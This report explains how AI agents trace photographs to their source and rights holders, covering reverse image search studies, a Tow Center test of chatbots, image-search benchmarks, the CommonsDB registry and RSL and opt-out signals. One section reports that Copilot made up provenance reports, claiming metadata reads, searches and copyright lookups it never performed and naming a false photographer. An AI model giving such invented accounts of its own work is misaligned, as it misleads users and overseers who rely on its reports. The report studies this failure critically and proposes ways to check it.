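Each engine searches only the images it has collected, and these collections differ. TinEye does not index social networks such as Facebook and LinkedIn. According to FotoForensics' *Tutorial*, an undated guide for image investigators, Google indexes new pictures faster than TinEye but is worse at finding cropped or edited versions. The engines have changed over the years, so this comparison may be out of date.

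Engines also return two kinds of result: pages that contain the submitted picture and pictures that look similar. Jones and Oyen (2022), in *Abstract Images Have Different Levels of Retrievability Per Reverse Image Search Engine*, shrank 380 images from Wikimedia Commons, removed their file names and submitted them to Baidu, Bing, Google and Yandex. They used fingerprints to check whether the engines had found the same image. When Google listed pages containing a photograph, the first page was correct 82% of the time. In its list of similar pictures, fewer than 15% of results were the same image. For diagrams, the first page it listed was correct only 37% of the time.

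These images were a favourable case because the researchers chose a site that all four engines index well. The gap between Google's two lists is probably the more lasting finding, since an agent that takes its answer from the list of similar pictures will usually return somebody else's photograph.

### The ten press photographs

In August 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether AI chatbots could trace photographs. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) reports the results. The researchers gave ten news pictures by photojournalists from prominent agencies to seven chatbots: two versions of ChatGPT (o4-mini-high and GPT-5), Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. They asked each chatbot whether each picture was real, where and when it originated, and who it came from. A fact-checker could have answered these questions fairly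 quickly by following links from a reverse image search.

An answer counted as correct only if it gave the right place, date and photographer. Only 14 of the 280 answers (5%) met this standard. GPT-5 was correct just over a quarter of the time, so it must account for most of the 14 if each chatbot received a similar number of queries. The chatbots identified the place most often, then the date, then the photographer, whose name is the most useful of the three to an agent seeking permission to reuse a picture.

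The "deep research" modes, in which a chatbot searches for longer, produced more answers but not necessarily more correct ones.

### Why a description finds the wrong picture

Most of the chatbots described the picture in words, searched the web for those words and refined the search as they went, instead of searching with the picture itself. GPT-5 sometimes seemed to run a real reverse image search and returned addresses of pages that contained the photograph. CJR considers this part of the reason it did better.

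One of the ten pictures, by Alberto Saiz of the Associated Press, shows people walking through flooded streets in Valencia on 30 October 2024. Google's reverse image search found news articles with this exact picture, many of which clearly credited it. Perplexity used a European number plate, stone trim on the buildings and brown floodwater to identify the flood, then searched for photographers who had covered it. This was the only one of the ten pictures for which it got everything right. Grok identified many of the same clues but gave too much weight to the words "Venice Beach" on someone's shirt, and placed the flood in Venice, Italy.

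Even an accurate description can lead to the wrong photograph. ChatGPT's o4-mini-high mistook a picture of a house in Morocco after the 2023 earthquake for one of a shelled house in Ukraine. The description "a kitchen with a partly collapsed ceiling" fits both pictures because it leaves out how the objects are arranged. An image fingerprint records that arrangement, which differs between the two kitchens.

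The same mistake could lead the walking company's agent to assign the wrong licence to the blog's picture. The agent might describe the picture as "a mountain lake at dawn with a wooden jetty", find a CC0 photograph that fits those words, and conclude that the blog's picture is free to use. The description and the CC0 label would both be correct, but the label would belong to a different photograph.

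Descriptions are more useful when no indexed copy exists. The chatbots the Tow Center tested could read blurred street signs, and CJR cites an investigation by Bellingcat, a group that analyses online evidence, in which ChatGPT models beat Google Lens at working out where pictures were taken. The system in *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) searches for video in a similar way. It turns clues from sampled frames into a search query, then refines the query as it compares the footage it finds with the video it is checking. An agent checking a photograph should start with a reverse image search and, if that finds nothing, search using a description of what the photograph shows.

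### Checks that Copilot made up

Some of the chatbots also gave false accounts of how they had reached their answers. Copilot produced whole provenance reports with invented tools, coordinates and sources. For a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar, it claimed to have

- read the camera metadata, although the file was a screenshot that contained none;
- searched with Google Lens, TinEye and Yandex;
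- used Bellingcat's tool for working out a location from shadows;
- looked up the photo credit in the public records of the US Copyright Office.

It concluded that "John Smith" had taken the picture at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow on 23 June 2025.

This report listed the checks a careful investigator would make, and all of them appeared to agree, so a reader might have been less suspicious of it than of a wrong answer with no supporting evidence. The walking company could have filed the report as proof that it had looked for the owner. CJR does not report how often chatbots invented checks, and could not have known in every case, because the researchers saw only what the chatbots wrote.

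A company that runs its own agent can check whether the agent actually ran a reverse image search. The software that connects the model to its tools can log every request and response, independently of what the model later writes. If the log contains no request to TinEye, the agent didn't search TinEye. When the agent does run a search, it should save the addresses of the matching pages so that a person can open them and see whether the picture is there.

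### Newer agents with real image search

The Tow Center does not appear to have repeated its test with newer models. Researchers have since given agents proper image-search tools, but mostly to answer other kinds of questions.

*MMSearch-Plus* (Tao, Teng and colleagues, 2026) contains 311 tasks about pictures taken from online videos and scientific papers. One task shows a concert and asks when the singer performed. The agent has to identify the festival from lyrics, signs and a stage prop, then find the schedule. OpenAI's o3 model did best. It answered 15.1% of the questions correctly without searching, 19.3% when given image search results, and 36.0% when it could search freely with both text and images. People with a web browser and up to 20 minutes per task answered 22.8% correctly.

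These figures are a poor measure of how well agents trace a photograph to its source, because Tao and colleagues deliberately chose pictures that Google's image search could not find directly. All the models ran more text searches than image searches, even though they had both tools. In the Gemini 2.5 Pro failures that the researchers examined, the most common problem, at 51.1%, was that the agent never found a relevant page.

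*VisBrowse-Bench* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 169 questions, each of which required evidence from several images. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 47.6%. Adding reverse image search, image search by keyword and cropping to text search raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 38.5% to 40.2%, or three more questions, and GPT-5.2's from 26.0% to 28.4%. The tools may have found copies even when the score did not improve, because finding a copy was at most the first step and an agent could still go wrong at any later one.

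| Test | What the agent had to do | Best result | Is this source tracing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tow Center | Name the place, date and photographer of a press picture | GPT-5, just over 25% | Yes, as far as the photographer |
| Tao and colleagues | Answer a question about the event behind a picture | o3, 36.0% | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answer questions that need evidence from several images | Claude Opus 4.6, 47.6% | No |
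| Yu and colleagues | Find everything false in a manipulated video | GPT-5.5, 43.2% of videos | Partly: it has to find related footage |

The tasks are too different for the percentages to show whether agents have improved since 2025. None of the four tests covered who could license the picture.

*MemeTrace* (2026) describes an agent that comes closer to source tracing. It reads the text on a meme and looks for the picture in a local database. A separate component then checks whether there is enough evidence for each of the eleven fields in the final report. If there isn't, the agent runs a reverse image search and then text searches until it has filled the gaps. This order makes sense for photographs too, since the agent looks for the picture before it relies on words. Memes are hard to trace, however, because a viral picture may exist in hundreds of variants and have no identifiable origin,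 as FotoForensics warns.

### When a search finds nothing

Every chatbot in the Tow Center test labelled at least one of the real photographs as AI-generated, and o4-mini-high did so with six of the ten. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photographer's widely published picture of destruction in Gaza. It wrote that a thorough reverse search had not found the picture at any reputable outlet or agency, and that such a striking scene would have been in the news.

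TinEye explains that a search without results means only that its index contains no match. The picture may be on a page the crawler has never visited, or the index may contain a copy altered too much for the fingerprints to match. If the index holds a share *c* of genuine photographs and the search can match a share *d* of those, it will find nothing for a share 1 − *cd* of genuine photographs.

If *c* is 60% and *d* is 75%, close to the best result of Kazempourradi and colleagues, the search finds nothing for 55% of genuine photographs. Given 900 genuine pictures and 100 new AI images with no copies online, it would find nothing for 495 of the genuine pictures and all 100 AI images, so 83% of the pictures without a match would be genuine. The shares are invented, but under any similar assumptions, an agent that treated "no match" as "AI-generated" would be wrong most of the time.

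As with a misleading AI label, an agent that makes this mistake may also conclude that the photograph has no copyright.

*EviScene* (2026), a project on checking the facts in images, gives its agent instructions that guard against this error. They tell the agent to treat a failed search as showing only that this particular query found no matching trace, and to treat reverse image search results as unverified candidates. Agents may not obey such instructions, since in Copyright-Bench they often read a notice and then ignored it.

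### From a copy to the origin

A copy shows the agent one place where the picture has appeared. To find the origin, the agent needs to know which copy came first, and search engines cannot show that directly. TinEye can sort results by "oldest", but its *Can I sort my results?* explains that this date is when TinEye's crawler found the image, not when the image went online. Similarly, Google's *Learn more about an image* says that the "About this image" feature estimates when Google may first have seen the picture or a similar one.

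The order in which websites publish a photograph can easily differ from the order in which a crawler finds it. In the invented example of the lake photograph, the photographer published it first, but the crawler reached her small website last.

| Copy | Goes online | Crawler finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Photographer's website | March 2019 | June 2023 |
| Travel blog | May 2020 | July 2020 |
| Stock library | January 2021 | February 2021 |

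When TinEye's results are sorted by "oldest", the blog comes first, so an agent that treats the first result as the origin will credit the blogger. If the photographer had posted the picture only on Facebook, TinEye would not list her copy.

TinEye's *How do I find the copyright owner of an image?* suggests including pages that are no longer online and sorting results by image size, because creators tend to publish large versions of their own pictures. An agent can also read the pages themselves. A blog post that thanks a photographer by name is better evidence of origin than any crawl date, but several pages with the same credit may only have copied one another.

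### From the origin to the rights holder

An agent that correctly identifies where a photograph came from may still not know whom to ask for permission to reuse it. Saiz took the Valencia photograph for the Associated Press, so a request to reuse it would probably have to go to the agency. All 14 fully correct answers in the Tow Center test named the photographer, but the researchers did not ask who controlled the rights.

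A match on a stock library's website is often the most useful because the library sells licences. TinEye can filter its results to show only stock libraries, or only collections such as Wikimedia, which usually display the copyright status more clearly than other websites. The agent still has to open the page and read the terms for that picture. TinEye says it cannot give permission to use any picture in its results because it does not own them.

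The websites that a reverse image search finds usually can't give permission either. A newspaper that bought only the right to print the Valencia photograph cannot license it to the walking company, even if the newspaper's page shows the same photograph and credits it correctly.

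## CommonsDB and other registries of works

An agent can use a reverse image search to find a newspaper that printed a photograph, but most photographs have no official record of who owns them. Copyright begins automatically, and the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, bars member countries from requiring foreign authors to register a work before it is protected. Keller and Posth (2026) point out in *From a Registry to a Registry Ecosystem* that Europe therefore has no public record of what is protected, by whom or under what conditions.

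There are many voluntary registries of works. A study for the European Union Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO) identified hundreds of rights databases in Europe, according to *Reflecting on the CommonsDB Final Conference* (McCarthy, 2026). A registry entry shows that somebody made a claim about a work. If the registry checks identities and dates, the entry also shows who made the claim and when. It does not show that the claim is true, and a missing entry does not weaken the owner's copyright.

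### Who makes the entries in CommonsDB

CommonsDB is an EU-funded pilot registry of public-domain and openly licensed works. It stores information about image files but not the images themselves. The four labels it accepts are the Public Domain Mark, CC0, CC BY and CC BY-SA (Keller, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025, *CommonsDB feasibility study Part 1*). It excludes licences that forbid commercial use or adaptations, so the walking company could use any correctly listed photograph on its home page, provided it met the licence conditions. But an agent cannot use the registry to confirm that a photograph is off limits, because a query returns either an open label or nothing.

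Five organisations supply the entries in CommonsDB, which are called declarations: the Europeana Foundation, Wikimedia Sverige, the Netherlands Institute for Sound and Vision, the National Gallery of Denmark and the Rijksmuseum. For each declaration, the supplying organisation computes an identifier from the image file, adds a label and a link to the page where the work appears, and signs the result. Open Future, the non-profit that leads the project, checks each organisation's identity and issues a credential that connects the organisation to its signing key. An outside authority adds a timestamp to the declaration.

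The organisation that signs a declaration may not have determined the copyright status itself. Europeana gathers records from museums and archives and relies on them to determine the status. Wikimedia Sverige, the Swedish branch of the Wikimedia movement, declares files from Wikimedia Commons, where volunteers review one another's uploads. Keller and colleagues expected the two approaches to differ in accuracy. An agent can therefore use a valid signature from either supplier to identify who submitted the label, but it still has to find out who decided on it.

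Identity checks have also been hard to extend to more suppliers. *From a Registry to a Registry Ecosystem* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on Keller and Posth's paper, quotes their finding that few institutions with relevant collections have the qualified credentials the system needs.

### How the ISCC identifies a picture

CommonsDB identifies files by their International Standard Content Code (ISCC), which became an ISO standard in 2024. Anyone who has a file can compute its code with free software, so a photographer and an agent do not need to exchange an identifier. DW's *Why content needs a fingerprint not just a watermark* notes that the same system covers text, images, audio and video.

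An image's ISCC normally has four parts. The table shows what happens to each if the travel blog shrinks the lake photograph and strips its metadata.

| Part | What software computes it from | Effect of shrinking and stripping |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Code | The title and description | Changes if these are lost |
| Content-Code | How the picture looks | Stays the same or changes slightly |
| Data-Code | The file's bytes, so that similar files get similar codes | Changes |
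| Instance-Code | The exact bytes, using an ordinary hash | Changes |

If the Instance-Code matches, the agent has the same file that the supplier declared. If only the Content-Code is close, the agent has a picture that looks similar to the declared one and must compare the two. Most images on websites are resized copies, so an agent will usually find only a close Content-Code.

The ISCC identifies a file, not a work in the legal sense. If two museums scan the same print, each scan is a separate file with its own entry, and Keller and colleagues acknowledge that the ISCC cannot determine automatically that both show the same work. An agent that looks up one scan might therefore miss a declaration made for the other.

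### What a query returns

A person can upload a picture to the CommonsDB Explorer, a public website. Software can use three programming interfaces (Downes, 2026). A company that checks many images can also keep its own copy of the registry. McCarthy reports that one of the project's developers showed the whole registry running on an ordinary small computer at the final conference. An agent using such a copy could check a client's unpublished designs without sending them to anyone.

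If the lake photograph is in the registry under CC BY-SA, the agent gets the ISCC, the signatures and timestamps, and links to the licence and the photograph's page. These establish the declared status but are not enough to credit the photographer. In the 2025 design, the creator's name and the credit line are optional and appear only in a fuller record outside the registry. An agent that reads only the short record could correctly find that the company may use the photograph, then break the licence by publishing it without a credit. The agent should fetch the full record and open the linked page before downloading the picture.

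The fuller record also has an optional field for why a work is in the public domain. Wikimedia Commons often records a reason, such as the author's date of death, but Europeana generally does not. When a work has a Public Domain Mark but no reason, an agent has no fact, such as a date of death, that it can check independently.

### When two declarations disagree

Two suppliers may declare the same or very similar files with different labels. Keller and colleagues distinguish cases where one label is wrong from cases where both are right. Both may be right if, for example, the owner released a photograph under two Creative Commons licences, or if its copyright has expired in only some countries.

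*CommonsDB Feasibility Study* (McCarthy and Keller, 2026) describes a system that detects conflicting records for the same work and asks the suppliers to correct them. This leaves the decision to the people who know the collection, but an agent that needs a picture for a company's home page today may have to act before anyone has answered. If one entry is labelled CC0 and another CC BY-SA, following the stricter licence protects the company only if at least one supplier is right that the photograph is open.

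The registry's scope also limits which conflicts it can detect. It has no label for "all rights reserved", so a photographer who objects to a CC0 declaration cannot add a competing entry that reserves her rights. She has to persuade the supplier or the operator to correct the record. Until then, an agent that searches only CommonsDB will find no sign of a dispute.

### How much CommonsDB covers

Price (2026) reported in *Openly Licensed Works* that the registry grew from about 250,000 declarations in January 2026 to more than one million by the end of March. Keller and Posth put the total at over 6.6 million on 1 October.

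That is still a small share of the open images online. Keller and colleagues counted more than 117 million files on Wikimedia Commons alone in 2025. Even if every declaration were for a different Commons file, the registry would cover less than 6% of that collection. When visitors to a 2025 conference tried the Explorer, some of their uploads returned no match. Open Future's *CommonsDB Explorer goes live at GLAM Wiki* attributes this to the registry's small size at the time.

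The pilot ended with a conference on 14 September 2026. According to Open Future's *CommonsDB Final Conference* (2026), deciding who should run such a registry, and on what basis, is harder than building one. Keller and Posth propose a network of registries close to the people who know the works, with the EUIPO setting standards and offering a combined view. The EUIPO already runs databases of orphan works and of works no longer sold. Wolters Kluwer's *The EUIPO’s Metadata Mapping Study* says that technical standards will not be enough unless organisations have a reason to record good information. This may be a particular problem for public-domain works, because nobody can earn licence fees by registering them.

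### Registries of owners and of open works

An agent looking for the owner of a protected photograph needs a different kind of registry. The PLUS Coalition, a non-profit founded by groups that create, sell and use pictures, runs one for image rights. Photographers, agencies and other rights holders enter their contact details and receive an identifier that they can embed in their files. The licensor field that IPTC looked for in news images comes from the vocabulary PLUS developed. If a photographer changes her email address, she can update her entry, and the identifier in old files will still lead to her. But PLUS relies on her statement that the pictures are hers. Its registry is also mainly a website for people to search, so software may not have open access to it.

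US Copyright Office records carry more legal weight. If an owner registers a work before publication or within five years after it, US courts presume that the copyright is valid and that the facts in the certificate are true, unless someone proves otherwise. The Office examines applications but generally accepts the applicant's account of who made the work. Its online catalogue is hard to use for photographs. Users can search it by title, name or registration number but not by image, so an agent that knows only what the lake photograph looks like cannot look it up. One registration can also cover up to 750 photographs. The catalogue may name a former owner, because buyers of copyrights do not have to record the transfer.

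Works first published in the United States from 1931 to 1963 lost their copyright after 28 years unless the owner renewed it. If a careful search finds no renewal record for a photograph first published in those years, it may well be in the public domain. The search has to include the magazine or book in which the photograph appeared, because renewing the publication's copyright could also renew the photograph's.

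Wikimedia Commons and Openverse help an agent find a picture it can use. On Commons, the uploader states the licence, and volunteers delete files they find to be wrongly labelled. For some files, volunteers have also checked an email from the owner or the licence on the original website. Openverse is a search engine for more than 800 million openly licensed and public-domain images and audio files, which it finds on sites such as Flickr, Commons and museum websites. It copies the licence information from those sites and tells users to verify it.

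| Source | Who vouches for the entry | Can software query it? |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsDB | One of five suppliers, with a signature | Yes, by picture |
| PLUS | The rights holder who registered | Mainly a website for people |
| US Copyright Office | The applicant, after an official examination | Yes, by text only |
| Wikimedia Commons | The uploader, with checks by volunteers | Yes, including licence and author |
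| Openverse | The website where it found the work | Yes, including licence and a ready-made credit line |

These sources often depend on one another. If someone posts another person's photograph on Flickr under CC BY, a volunteer may copy it to Commons, and Openverse may list both copies. Wikimedia Sverige may also declare the Commons file in CommonsDB. An agent would find the same licence in four places, all based on the uploader's false claim. It should follow the links back to the earliest page and check whether the account there plausibly belongs to the photographer.

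SPDX, which often appears in licence-checking software, is a list of standard short names for licences, such as CC-BY-4.0. It does not list works, so an agent can use it to interpret a label but not to find out whether the label applies to a particular photograph.

### Carol Highsmith and Getty Images

The American photographer Carol Highsmith has given tens of thousands of photographs to the Library of Congress for the public to use without charge. In December 2015, a company acting for the stock library Alamy sent her foundation a letter demanding $120 for showing one of her own photographs on the foundation's website.

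Highsmith also found thousands of her photographs for sale at Getty Images. In July 2016, she sued Getty, Alamy and others over 18,755 photographs, seeking more than $1 billion. Since she had given up her copyright, she relied largely on a US law against false copyright information. She argued that the companies had presented themselves as the photographs' owners or the owners' agents and had left out her name. Getty replied that charging for public-domain pictures is different from claiming to own them.

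Later that year, a federal judge in New York dismissed much of the case, including the federal claims, and the parties settled the rest out of court in November. The companies gained no copyright in the photographs, and the public could still use the Library's copies for free. But the outcome did not establish that a stock library must tell customers when a picture is available free elsewhere.

If a reverse image search for a Highsmith photograph leads to a stock library, the walking company could pay for a picture it could have used for free. A price shows only that a business is selling access. Before paying for a photograph that may be in the public domain, an agent should look for it at the museum, library or government agency most likely to hold the original.

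### Missing entries, wrong entries and changed licences

A missing entry in CommonsDB, like a missing copyright notice, leaves a photograph's status unresolved. A false entry is more dangerous because the company may act on it. Keller and colleagues note that copyright infringement generally does not require intent or negligence, so relying in good faith on a signed declaration would not by itself protect the company from a claim. CommonsDB cannot independently verify what its suppliers submit, and errors spread to every synchronised copy of the registry, but the signature identifies an organisation that can correct them.

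As with other fingerprints, a near-match can lead an agent to apply a correct declaration to the wrong picture. For example, photos taken in a burst may have similar Content-Codes, but if the photographer released only one of them under CC BY, the licence doesn't cover the others. An agent should accept a near-match only after comparing details that would differ between exposures, such as the shape of the clouds or the position of a boat.

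A photographer may release a picture under CC BY and change the label to "all rights reserved" two years later. Creative Commons licences are irrevocable, so she cannot withdraw permission from people who already rely on the licence and follow its terms. But a company that used the picture may still have to prove that the licence once existed. A timestamped declaration or an archived copy of the page from before the change would help, so an agent should save its evidence when it chooses the picture. Such evidence does not help if the person who granted the licence had no right to do so. Keller and colleagues give the example of a co-author whose role is established decades later and who then objects to the licence.

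A Public Domain Mark can be right in one country and wrong in another. Suppose a German photographer published a picture of a lake in 1935 and died in 1950. The picture's German copyright expired at the end of 2020, 70 years after the photographer's death. In 1996, US law restored copyright in many foreign works. If it restored copyright in this picture, the US copyright lasts until the end of 2030, 95 years after publication. A German museum could apply the mark correctly, but a walking company that used the picture to advertise to Americans could still infringe the US copyright.

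European law has further exceptions. Someone who lawfully publishes an old, previously unpublished photograph after its copyright has expired can get 25 years of new protection. In France and Poland, an author's right to be named never expires, so a company publishing there may have to credit a photographer whose work is otherwise free to use. An agent therefore has to check where the company will publish the picture, as well as where the photographer lived and when the picture first appeared.

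## Really Simple Licensing and other terms websites publish for machines

If no registry lists the lake photograph, the agent can still read the terms of the website where it found the picture. Many sites publish some of their terms in machine-readable form. Most of these terms concern AI training and search engines, so the agent can seldom tell from them whether a walking company may put a photograph on its home page.

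Really Simple Licensing (RSL) comes closest to a full licence. The RSL Collective, a non-profit, published version 1.0 on 10 December 2025, with editors from companies such as Condé Nast, Yahoo and Fastly. *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 1.0 Specification* (2025) explicitly covers web agents by defining a client as any crawler, agent or application that retrieves or processes content under an RSL licence.

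### From robots.txt to a licence

Suppose the newspaper that printed the lake photograph uses RSL. Its robots.txt then contains a line like this:

```
License: lakenews.example/terms.xml
```

The agent follows the link to a short XML file. This invented sample leaves out the standard opening line and the full web addresses.

```
<content url="/travel/" server="licences.example">
  <license>
    <permits type="usage">search ai-input</permits>
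    <payment type="crawl">
      <amount currency="EUR">0.02</amount>
    </payment>
  </license>
</content>
```

The agent interprets it in four steps.

1. **Scope.** These terms apply to everything in the site's travel section. If a single page has its own licence, that one takes precedence, and if two licences conflict, the agent must follow the most restrictive combination.
2. **Uses.** The newspaper permits search and AI input, which means giving the content to a model so that it can produce an answer. Once a licence lists permitted uses, it excludes all others, so this one rules out training.
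3. **Price.** The agent owes two cents each time it fetches something. If the file gave no payment terms, the licence would be free.
4. **Server.** Because the file names a licence server, the agent must get a licence there before it fetches anything. This applies even to free licences.

To get the licence, the agent sends the server its ID and password, the terms it wants and the address of the content. If the server accepts, it returns a token, a string of characters that proves the agent has a licence. The newspaper's website can refuse requests without a valid token, using the standard web codes 401 (unauthorised) or 402 (payment required).

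The ID and password come from registering with whoever runs the server. A company that crawls millions of pages can register in advance, but an agent that comes across the newspaper halfway through a task probably won't have them unless its developer or user has already registered. The agent also needs authority to spend the user's money. If it lacks either the login or the authority, it should ask the user or look for another picture.

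A publisher can link to an RSL licence in robots.txt, but can also attach one to the web server's response, the page, a news feed or the image file. The specification requires clients to check all of these places, and to check again after 30 days unless the publisher sets a different period. Some licences also require reports on how the client used the content. An agent that cannot produce the required kind of report must treat the use as unlicensed.

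### What an RSL permission covers

RSL has six terms for uses: search, AI training, AI input, AI indexing, all AI uses and all automated processing. None of them describes publishing a photograph on a website. Paying two cents lets the agent open the newspaper's page and use it to answer a question, but doesn't give the walking company the right to display the photograph.

If a site prohibits AI input, a strict reading would bar an agent from showing its model any photograph from the site, even one that the photographer has released under CC BY and anyone may publish.

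An RSL file can grant permission to publish by linking to another licence, and the specification gives CC BY as an example. The agent then has to follow the conditions of CC BY, including crediting the creator. But the licence applies to everything in the part of the site that the file specifies. If a newspaper put its whole travel section under CC BY, the file would also cover agency photographs that the newspaper had bought only the right to print.

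A publisher can add a contact address for the rights holder and a warranty that it owns the rights. A warranty is better evidence of ownership than a licence link alone, although a publisher that misunderstands its contract with an agency could give an incorrect one in good faith.

### Other signals on the same site

The agent may find other machine-readable terms in robots.txt or in the web server's response.

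| Signal | Sample | What it governs | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt rule | Disallow: /photos/ | Fetching files | Internet standard since 2022 |
| Shared training token | User-Agent: __usage_ai-training | AI training | Individual draft; four AI companies plan to support it |
| IETF AI preferences | Content-Usage: train-ai=n | AI training, probably also search | Working drafts without consensus |
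| Content-Signal | Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no | Search, AI input and AI training | Cloudflare's vocabulary, proposed as a standard in 2025 |
| TDMRep | tdm-reservation: 1 | Text and data mining | Community specification |
| Creative Commons signals | Credit | Conditions for AI use | Proposal, with related terms in RSL |

The agent can't learn from these lines whether it may republish a picture. If the travel blog's robots.txt lets every bot fetch every page, the agent may download the lake photograph, but that doesn't affect the photographer's copyright. A museum might block bots from a folder of public-domain scans to reduce the load on its server. The company could still lawfully publish those scans if it got them another way.

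The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published the standard for robots.txt in September 2022. A publisher that wants to refuse AI training in robots.txt has to name each company's crawler. On 30 October 2026, an Anthropic engineer proposed a single name for AI training in general (Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*). The IETF has not endorsed the draft. But according to Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, Microsoft will honour the signal from 1 February 2027 and Google from early 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised support without giving a date.

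The same line will have different effects at different companies. Rijo reports that at Google, it will also keep a site out of Gemini answers that cite web pages, while Microsoft will let sites state separate preferences for training and for such answers.

The IETF also has a working group on AI preferences, which began nearly two years ago. Cooper (2026) writes in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that the group has almost agreed on definitions of training and search. It is still arguing about uses of content outside training, such as retrieving a page to answer a question, which is the category closest to what web agents do. The August 2026 draft of *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) carries a warning that its contents do not reflect the group's consensus.

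Content-Signal lines already use the term "AI input" for this disputed category, and RSL adopted the same vocabulary. *AIPREF Content Signals* (2025) is a proposal to the IETF to standardise such categories. Anyone may submit a proposal of this kind.

TDMRep, the Text and Data Mining Reservation Protocol, comes from publishers and others in a community group at the web standards body W3C. A site can reserve its text and data mining rights in a file called tdmrep.json, in the page itself or in the server's response, and can link to a policy with licensing terms. W3C's *TDM Reservation Protocol* stresses that the signal means "rights reserved" rather than a refusal. A company that finds it can therefore still ask for a licence.

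Creative Commons' signals, which are separate from its licences, state what an AI developer should give in return for using content, such as credit. Creative Commons also worked with the RSL Collective to add "contribution" to RSL's payment types, according to its *Integrating Choices in Open Standards*. A contribution is money or other support for the content or the wider community around it. In October 2026, Creative Commons was still asking the European Commission to support websites' freedom to use such signals.

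The C2PA training assertion and the data-mining field in image metadata store similar preferences inside the file, so those preferences can stay with a picture when it is copied from the site.

### The European rule on opt-outs

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets people copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of content to find patterns and other information. The exception does not apply if the rights holder has expressly reserved that use in an appropriate way, such as machine-readable means for online content.

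If the lake photograph has no opt-out, an agent that collects landscape pictures in the EU to train an image model can generally copy it under the data mining exception. The walking company's agent can't rely on that exception, because its use is not data mining.

The AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for identifying and complying with these opt-outs. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice have promised to obey robots.txt and other appropriate protocols. The code does not specify which other protocols qualify, so the Commission consulted on a list until 23 January 2026. It plans to review the list at least every two years, according to CADE Project's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*.

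CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?* reports that the consultation evaluated seven protocols and found strong disagreement. A first workshop in June also ended in disagreement, and the Commission delayed the second, according to Disruptive Competition Project's *Copyright & AI*. That commentary sides with the technology industry and criticizes the Commission for excluding the industry's trade associations. The Commission does not appear to have published a list since. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), from October, still describes the lack of an agreed standard as a problem and proposes an EU registry of opt-outs.

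Much of the argument is about whether an opt-out should apply to a web location or to a file. The Disruptive Competition Project favours the location-based robots.txt because platforms strip file metadata and anyone can alter it. It also warns that signals can contradict each other, as when a site reserves its rights through TDMRep but allows OpenAI's crawler.

These objections are fair, but robots.txt has a weakness too. Only the person who runs a website can edit its robots.txt, so a photographer whose picture appears in a newspaper cannot add a refusal there. Even if she could, it would not apply to a copy on another site. An agent collecting training data in the EU should therefore check both the site and the picture file, and treat a refusal in either as a reason not to copy the picture.

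### What news sites publish

Metawatch, IPTC's monthly crawl of news sites, also records these signals. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* gives, for each of 63 bots, the share of 509 sites whose robots.txt blocked it from the whole site in November 2026. The table shows seven of these bots.

| Bot | Operator | What it fetches pages for | Sites blocking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCBot | Common Crawl | A public web archive, often used for training | 41.3% |
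| GPTBot | OpenAI | Training | 38.1% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Training | 37.5% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | A user's request | 24.8% |
| Claude-User | Anthropic | A user's request | 18.3% |
| Gemini-Deep-Research | Google | A user's request | 7.7% |
| bingbot | Microsoft | Search | 1.2% |

About half the sites (50.9%) block none of the 63 bots, and a quarter block more than 20. A site that blocks a bot only from its photo folder counts as open, so the figures understate how many publishers restrict access to their pictures.

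The newer signals are rare. Only eight (4%) of the 194 sites that block GPTBot also publish a TDMRep file. If an agent collecting training data looked only for TDMRep files, it would miss the refusals on the other 186 sites.

RSL is rarer still. IPTC's *RSL — License* lists only two of 502 news publishers as having an RSL licence in July 2026, the German newspaper Bild and the Guardian, so an agent that looks for one on a news site will rarely find one. In January, the RSL Collective had told a committee of the British House of Lords that more than 1,500 publishers, technology companies and other organisations had announced support (RSL Collective's *The RSL 1.0 Standard*). Both numbers can be right, because a publisher can announce support without putting a licence on its site. RSL may also be more common outside the news industry.

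### Notices and bans behind the CommonPool dataset

CommonPool, a public collection for training AI models, contains 12.8 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) studied samples of the collection with English captions to find out how owners had tried to restrict these images.

Researchers searched a sample of 4.8 million images for copyright notices in three places. They found one in the file's camera metadata for 2.27% of the images, in the caption for 0.22% and in the picture itself for 0.09%. At most about 750 of the 123,096 images with a notice had one in more than one place, so an agent that checks only captions would miss most notices. From a larger sample, the researchers estimate that the full collection contains about 122 million English-captioned images with a notice.

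Watermarks were more common. The researchers checked 955 images by eye and found watermarks on 106, or 11%. The software detector with the best overall score found 59% of the watermarks, and about half the images it flagged had none. The detectors often mistook other text in a picture for a watermark.

They also read the terms of the 50 web domains that hosted the most images. Sites whose terms prohibited scraping supplied 60% of the images from these domains. A third came from sites that limited use to personal, research or non-commercial purposes. The 50 domains supplied only about 45% of the images in the sample, so these shares do not describe the whole collection.

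For many images, the researchers could not find the relevant terms. About 46% of the images from the top 50 domains came from delivery networks or hosting services, such as Amazon's storage servers. Those companies' terms do not show what the website displaying the image allowed, and CommonPool records the address of each image but not the address of the page it appeared on.

A web agent can run into the same problem when the travel blog's page is on one server and the lake photograph is on another, each with its own robots.txt. The agent should read both files before downloading the photograph, and keep the page's address so it can return to the blog's terms later.

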